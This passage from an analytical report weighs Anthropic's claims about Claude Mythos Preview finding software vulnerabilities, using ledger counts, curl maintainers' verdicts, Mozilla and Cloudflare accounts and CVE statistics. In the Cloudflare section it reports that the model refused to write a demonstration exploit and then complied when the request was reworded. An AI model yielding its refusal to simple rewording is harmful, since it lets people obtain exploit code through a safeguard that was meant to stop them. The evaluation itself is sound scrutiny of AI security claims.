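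The choice of findings probably explains much of the apparent return to the April level in November. Anthropic's dashboard shows that Claude had rated 1,430 of the 1,868 findings high or critical, and that the firms agreed that 96% of those were at least high. However, the comparison covers only reviewed findings in the ledger, which lists what Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic gives priority to serious bugs. A finding that a firm had downgraded from high to low was less likely to be listed, so the firms' ratings affected which findings were compared.

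The firms agreed less often with Claude's critical ratings than with its ratings overall. They kept only 170 of the 302 critical ratings (56%) and lowered most of the others to high. Across all severity levels, when the firms and Claude disagreed, Claude had given the higher rating three times out of four.

Some agreement would happen by chance, because both sides rated most findings high. With the same proportions of each rating but no connection between them, they would have agreed on about 46% of findings. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

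kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.880 − 0.458) / (1 − 0.458) ≈ 0.78

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The firms and Claude agreed well, though the firms may have partly deferred to Claude if they saw its rating before giving their own.

Garrity's September figures give the share of the same findings that each side rated high or critical, not how often the two sides agreed. If Claude rated 91.5% that way and maintainers only 51.3%, maintainers must have rated at least 40.2% of the findings lower than Claude did. That is a much larger disagreement than the one with the firms.

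Anthropic's explanation is that projects have their own severity rules, which Claude can't see. Garrity suspects that a generic prompt is the cause. He also regrets that the ledger leaves out the components of the standard severity score, such as whether an attacker needs an account and how much damage an attack could do. Those would show readers whether Claude misjudges how easily someone can reach a flaw or how much harm would follow. A firm that has reproduced a flaw is well placed to say whether it exists, but a maintainer who knows how people use the software is usually the better judge of how much it matters. A "high or critical" label in an announcement therefore deserves substantially less weight when it is based only on Claude's ratings.

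### 217 fixed or 629 patched

Garrity kept checking the ledger after it opened and found that its numbers often didn't match the dashboard's (*Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, 2026). In June, he counted 27 fixed findings, while Anthropic was citing 88 published advisories. The FreeBSD flaw, the one CVE he had been able to tie to the project in April, wasn't in the ledger then, though it is now. Ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline without Anthropic revealing them, and another 168 were due within a month.

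The ledger then wasn't updated until late August, so Anthropic didn't reveal those 178 findings there on time, even if they were made public elsewhere. Its policy allows extensions, so it may not have broken its own rules in every case. In September, Garrity added that the reveal dates in the ledger didn't match when the public could first see the entries. He also found 18 flaws that had been patched before Anthropic reported them, probably because someone else had found them too.

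His November count, as Infosecurity Magazine reports it, divides the ledger's 7,349 entries like this:

| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported to the maintainer, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |

The magazine wrongly says that the 5,276 entries left after removing duplicates and withdrawals "have been validated as real unique vulnerabilities". Most of them went to maintainers without outside review. Garrity asks how the 94.2% accounts for duplicates and withdrawn findings. The published definition counts duplicates as valid if the firms confirmed them, but it doesn't cover findings that Anthropic withdraws after a firm has approved them.

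The dashboard reports 629 patches, but the ledger it links to has only 217 entries marked as fixed. Together with the 4,866 entries in other categories, that makes 5,083, four fewer than the 5,087 findings Anthropic says it has reported. The roughly 412 missing patches must therefore be almost entirely among the entries not marked as fixed. Anthropic probably marks an entry as fixed only when it reveals the finding, which it generally does some weeks after the patch so that users have time to update.

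That delay can't explain the whole gap. Garrity noted in September that the dashboard already showed 421 patches when the ledger had 202 fixed entries. A 45-day wait for all 421 would have ended by late October, yet the ledger gained only 15 fixed entries between his two counts. Anthropic may have a backlog of entries to prepare, or may be holding some back because they mention other secret findings, as with the wolfSSL flaw. It also uses Claude to look for patches that maintainers released without an advisory, which may be slower to reach the ledger. Garrity suspects that AI helps produce the ledger and that people don't review it enough.

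Anthropic claims that maintainers have fixed 629 bugs, but it has not explained why this differs from the count of 217, which is closer to the number that an outsider can look up one by one.

### How long a missing patch can be an excuse

Garrity's harshest figure is that fewer than 1% of Anthropic's findings have been fixed. The arithmetic is right (217 of 37,966 is 0.6%), but the comparison is unfair because maintainers can't fix bugs they haven't been told about, and Anthropic hasn't reported most of the candidates. Of the findings it has reported, 12% have patches.

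Anthropic replies that patches lag behind discovery. In May, it gave three reasons for the low number at the time: most reports were recent, some maintainers had fixed bugs without announcing it, and maintainers had too much to do, with some asking Anthropic to slow down. All three are plausible, so the lack of a patch is much weaker evidence against a bug than a patch is evidence for one.

In the same post, Anthropic says that high- and critical-severity bugs take two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only bugs that already have patches, and only 75 of the 530 serious bugs Anthropic had reported by May had them. The average couldn't yet include the slowest cases, so it probably understates how long patching takes and is weak evidence that most of the serious bugs reported by May had patches by the middle of June.

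The excuse is also weaker for older reports. Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports by May 22, more than five months before the November count. Even if all 629 patches belonged to those early reports, about 60% of the reports would still have had no known patch. The real share is probably higher, since some of the patches must belong to later reports, though removing duplicates from the 1,596 would lower it by an unknown amount. Some of the unpatched reports surely describe real bugs that an overworked volunteer has yet to fix. Others may describe bugs that are minor, or not vulnerabilities at all, as the maintainer of the data-transfer tool curl concluded about more than half of the reports he had analysed by early November.

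The totals don't distinguish these cases, but Anthropic could, because it records when it sent each report and whether the maintainer replied, patched the bug or rejected the finding. A table of outcomes by month of reporting would show how many of the oldest reports led to a patch and how many were rejected, without identifying any unpatched flaw.

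## Reports from maintainers and partner companies

Until Anthropic publishes such a table, the people who own the code are the best source on what became of its reports. They know what their software should forbid, so they can decide whether a finding is a vulnerability. Garrity lists other questions that maintainers can answer, such as whether an attacker can reach the faulty code, whether someone had already found the flaw, and whether it lies outside what the project promises to protect (its security boundary). For example, if the ticket scanner's developers wrote in its manual that theatres must reject long names before scanning, they may call the missing length check a documented limitation.

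Maintainers who only receive a report usually can't tell how many runs it took or whether the model worked alone. A company that runs the model on its own code could count the runs. Mozilla and Cloudflare both ran it on their own code and described their scaffolds and findings, but neither gave the number of runs.

### Five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl

Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, which he says has more than 20 billion installations. Anthropic offered open-source projects access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation, and Stenberg accepted the offer but never received access. Instead, someone with access scanned curl for him and sent a report on May 6, 2026. Stenberg didn't ask how many tokens the scan had used.

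The report covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After some hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, which it rated low in severity. Epoch AI wrote that the other four were false positives. Stenberg counted only three as false positives, because they described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions, and classed the fourth as an ordinary bug.

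Epoch AI also cites curl as evidence that Mythos Preview raises few false alarms, but three of the five vulnerabilities claimed in the curl report were false alarms. Stenberg's remark that there were barely any false positives was about roughly twenty other bugs, which the report had not called vulnerabilities. "Confirmed" seems to have meant only that someone or something had reread the code. The report's note on methods says that every candidate was checked against the source and doesn't mention running an exploit. It calls the work "hand-driven analysis using LLM subagents", which leaves unclear how much the person steered it.

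Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos was mainly marketing, and said he saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Those tools, chiefly AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI's Codex Security, had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. He acknowledged that they had easier bugs to find because they came first. He is in a good position to judge what the scan contributed to curl, but a single scan with an unknown prompt and budget is weak evidence of what the model could find.

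Many people responded that curl is among the most scrutinised programs in existence, as Stenberg notes in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). This scrutiny probably explains part of the result, but curl still had vulnerabilities to find. Security.NL's *Curl patcht bij komende release recordaantal door AI gevonden kwetsbaarheden* reports that curl had eleven confirmed vulnerabilities halfway through the same release cycle. Stenberg said that people had found the new ones with AI tools other than Mythos.

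Stenberg wrote on August 24 that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that Codex Security's list was empty. AISLE then sent 29 reports, and within days curl's team had accepted six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Fort (2026) presents this as a six-to-zero win in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*. AISLE has a product to sell, but Stenberg announced the zero result before AISLE's results existed, and curl's team judged the reports. However, the effort on each side is unknown, so AISLE may have searched much harder.

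In October, curl fixed another 22 vulnerabilities. One was serious enough that the project brought the release forward, according to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026). Most of the 22 had probably been in the code in August, so the empty lists were poor evidence that curl had no vulnerabilities.

### Forty-five reports in November

At the end of October, another curl maintainer, Max Dymond, enrolled the project in Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service that scans open-source projects on request. On November 5, the service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. Most of the claimed vulnerabilities apparently came with a way to reproduce the problem.

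Infosecurity Magazine gave an interim count. Stenberg had analysed 34 of the 45 reports, of which 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were low-severity ones. That left nine analysed reports without a stated outcome and 11 still to examine. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, published verdicts on all 45 on November 18:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Low-severity vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
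| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. The final vulnerability count is one lower than the interim count, so the team may have changed its mind about a report.

By these verdicts, the scanner identified a real problem in 41 of 45 reports (91%) but a vulnerability in only five (11%). The first figure is close to the 94.2% of findings that outside firms had judged valid for Anthropic. Most of a scanner's reports can therefore describe real problems even when the owner accepts few of them as vulnerabilities. Reproducing a problem doesn't settle whether it is a vulnerability, because it shows what the program does but not whether the program should forbid it.

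Stenberg said the reports were of high quality, but that the scanner was much too quick to call things vulnerabilities. Of these reports, 80% turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in 2026. Part of the difference is that curl has been raising its standard for a low-severity vulnerability and now dismisses more far-fetched ones. The scanner didn't exaggerate severity much. It rated 44 of the 45 low and one medium, which curl lowered to low.

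Even accurate reports took a lot of work. Stenberg found them too long. Some proposed patches were almost exactly right, but people more often had to write the fix themselves. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed on November 18. Stenberg says no user had ever run into most problems of this kind, and curl may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

The November batch isn't a clean test of Mythos, because Stenberg doesn't know which model produced it, and Gooding (2026), in *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*, reports that the scanner uses Mythos and other Claude models. The batch does have one advantage over a showcase: curl's team judged every claimed vulnerability in it, including the bad ones.

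### What four partners counted

The companies in Project Glasswing reported much more impressive results. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and Cloudflare, which runs and protects a large share of the world's websites, each published an account. Epoch AI summarises the accounts from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business.

| Company | Reported result | Exploits |
|---|---|---|
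| Mozilla | 271 bugs fixed in Firefox 150, with 180 rated high, 80 moderate and 11 low | Generally none, only test cases that trigger the bug |
| Cloudflare | 2,000 bugs, with 400 rated high or critical | Working proofs, some combining several bugs |
| Palo Alto Networks | A year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks | Low-severity bugs combined into serious exploits |
| AWS | "Additional opportunities" to strengthen some of its best-tested code | None in Epoch AI's summary |

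Mozilla's figure is the easiest to interpret, because *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains what Mozilla counted. A high rating means that normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the bug. Mozilla bases the rating on symptoms such as a memory error and assumes that an attacker could exploit any such error with enough effort. This is sensible for a browser maker, because building exploits would take time away from fixing bugs. But 180 high ratings are not evidence of 180 exploits, and most such bugs could not compromise Firefox by themselves.

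Mozilla also published 12 of the bug reports, chosen somewhat arbitrarily from different parts of the browser. Several describe ways out of the sandbox. These assume that an attacker has already taken over the process that displays web pages, so each demonstrates only one stage of an attack. The model could change Firefox's code in that process to imitate such an attacker, and Mozilla's reward programme for outside researchers has similar rules.

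Someone counting CVEs would have missed almost all of this work, because Mozilla groups internally found bugs under shared CVEs. Three CVEs cover 316 bugs in Firefox 150, including the 271. Mozilla says some other browser makers create no CVEs for such bugs.

The count of 2,000 bugs at Cloudflare comes from Anthropic, which adds that Cloudflare's team considers the false-positive rate better than that of human testers. Cloudflare's own account, *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026), gives neither a bug count nor a false-positive rate. It says the company ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its code repositories, with a scaffold tuned to report too much. A second agent then tried to disprove each finding, and for flaws in shared code, other agents checked whether an attacker's input could reach them. A false-positive rate depends heavily on whether it is measured before or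 after these checks. Outsiders can't look up the bugs because Cloudflare found them in its own systems.

Cloudflare's most useful evidence concerns exploits. In the same scaffold, other leading models found "a fair number" of the same bugs but tended to stop before proving that an attacker could use them. Mythos Preview combined low-severity bugs into a more serious exploit, and it wrote and ran code to test its ideas. This agrees with the results of ExploitBench and Anthropic's Firefox 147 trial, and it comes from a company that owns the code. However, the model once confirmed several serious memory bugs and refused to write a demonstration exploit, then gave a different answer when someone reworded the request.

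The other two accounts give less information about Mythos Preview. Palo Alto Networks' comparison with a year of testing was about leading models in general, including OpenAI's, and its significance depends on how much testing the company normally does. AWS said that Mythos Preview was better than earlier models, but the "additional opportunities" it mentioned could be anything from serious flaws to minor code cleanup.

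### One finding in curl and 271 in Firefox

In *Mythos har hittat defekt i Curl*, Elektroniktidningen asked Stenberg why Mythos had found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox and only one in curl. He said he didn't know enough to explain the difference. The magazine suggested it could be because Firefox is much larger and may have been scanned many more times.

Size could explain a surprising amount. Suppose Firefox has 20 million lines of code, and the model finds vulnerabilities at the same rate per line in both programs. The expected number in curl is then

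271 × 178,000 / 20,000,000 ≈ 2.4

With an average of 2.4 findings, chance alone would produce one or none about 31% of the time. The contrast between 271 and one is therefore much weaker evidence that the two programs differ than it seems. The severity ratings are harder to explain by size, since curl's one finding was rated low and Mozilla rated only 11 of its 271 low. But Mozilla rates memory errors cautiously, and the curl scan found none.

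The Mozilla and curl scans also differed in effort. Mozilla built a scaffold on top of its existing fuzzing tools, adjusted it with the engineers who fixed the bugs, and ran many copies at once on chosen files. More than 100 people contributed code to the fixes. The published account of curl's first scan describes one person sending one report. Curl had already been using several AI scanners for most of a year, while Mozilla had not expanded its earlier experiments with language models because they produced too many false positives.

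The published accounts are also a selected sample, because Anthropic chose the companies that joined Project Glasswing at its launch, and a company for which the model found little would have less reason to write about it. Anthropic says that most partners found hundreds of high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in the first month, and more than ten thousand in total. This is better evidence than four favourable accounts because it covers most of the group, but it is Anthropic's own summary, and it leaves out who rated the severity.

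The partners weren't neutral either. Epoch AI notes that they received free credits for using the model. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks sell protection against the attacks that such models make easier, and Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. These interests are a good reason to discount praise like "exceptionally effective". They matter less for Mozilla's 271 fixes, which others can look for in Firefox's public code.

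Stenberg also had free use of the model, and he has a motive for sounding unimpressed. He told Elektroniktidningen that people would now want to prove him wrong by running more AI on curl, which would bring him more bug reports. His remarks on marketing therefore call for some caution, but this doesn't affect his verdicts on particular findings.

### More CVEs and more money

Epoch AI looked for a broader effect by counting high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 notable organisations whose software Mythos Preview had helped to check. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it, or about 3.6 times the baseline, in May. Epoch AI's later count, in *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026), found about 1,500 in June, more than 3.5 times the highest month before the model's announcement. The May and June multiples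 are not directly comparable, because a record month is a harder standard than the 2025 baseline.

An increase this large across 21 organisations is unlikely to result from one company's record-keeping. It is good evidence that people were finding or disclosing many more serious flaws. But a CVE doesn't normally show which model found the flaw, or whether a model found it at all, and there can be far fewer entries than bugs, as with Mozilla's grouped CVEs. OpenAI was also running a similar programme, Daybreak, over the same period.

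Epoch AI's main caution is that companies in Project Glasswing may have found more flaws because they searched much more, using up to $100 million in credits. The CVE count alone doesn't show how much of an increase came from the larger budget and how much from the new model. Suppose a company finds 100 vulnerabilities after spending $10,000 on an older model, then finds 300 with a new model and $100,000 of credits. If the older model would have found 280 with the larger budget, spending explains 180 of the extra 200. If it would have found only 120, spending explains 20 and the new model explains the other 180.

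Epoch AI is therefore less certain that Mythos Preview is better at finding vulnerabilities on a fixed budget than that it is better at exploiting them. It suspects that the practical benefit comes more from fewer false positives and better judgement of severity. The evidence on severity is mixed. Axios reports that XBOW found the model sometimes overstated the practical importance of its findings, and maintainers have rated many of Claude's findings less severe than Claude did.

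### An older model with the same budget

To distinguish the effect of a better model from the effect of more spending, a company could give an older model and a newer one the same code, scaffold and budget. The code would need to be a copy from before either model had scanned it, because otherwise the first model would already have found the easy bugs and left the hard ones for the second. The company would run each model several times, mix the reports, and have the code's owners judge them without knowing which model wrote which. It would also have to exclude flaws that could have been described in either model's training data.

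The company would have to decide whether "the same budget" means equal spending or equal numbers of tokens. Equal spending is the right choice for a defender deciding which model to buy. Equal numbers of tokens would be better for comparing ability, since newer models often cost more per token. Repeating the trial at several budgets would show whether the older model catches up when the budget is larger.

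A reader asked Stenberg whether he could run Mythos on an older version of curl for a comparison like this. He replied that he would leave it to someone else, since he mostly cared about improving curl.

Mozilla's figures come fairly close. It fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Besides the 271, outsiders reported 41, and the remaining 111 fell into three roughly equal groups:

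- bugs that Mythos Preview found but Mozilla fixed in other releases
- bugs that other models found in the same scaffold
- bugs that Mozilla found with other methods, such as fuzzing

In that scaffold, Mythos Preview therefore accounted for about 308 fixes and other models for about 37. But Mozilla doesn't say how much it spent on each model, and it had already fixed many of the bugs that Opus 4.6 could find.

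Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, quotes a Mozilla announcement that makes a less useful comparison, between the 271 and the 22 security bugs that Opus 4.6 had found for Firefox 148. Anthropic sent Mozilla the earlier bugs in February, before Mozilla built its own scaffold, so the scaffold had probably changed as well as the model. 80,000 Hours' *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* uses monthly totals. Fixes rose from about 25 a month in 2025 to about 65 in February and March, when Mozilla was using Opus 4.6 in its scaffold, and then jumped in April. 80,000 Hours infers that the scaffold and Mythos each had a large effect. That is plausible, but by April Mozilla was also running more copies and had more people working on fixes.

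Anthropic's private test on OSS-Fuzz projects is better controlled because it compares models on the same test, though not necessarily at the same cost. Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview triggered a crash in 76.7% of trials and the publicly available Opus 4.8 in 61.5%. A crash is only a rough measure of discovery, but a lead of 15 points is far smaller than the hundredfold difference between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 in writing Firefox exploits. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6, which accounts for some of the contrast. Even so, the result suggests that many of the bugs Anthropic's partners found with Mythos Preview were within reach of other models.
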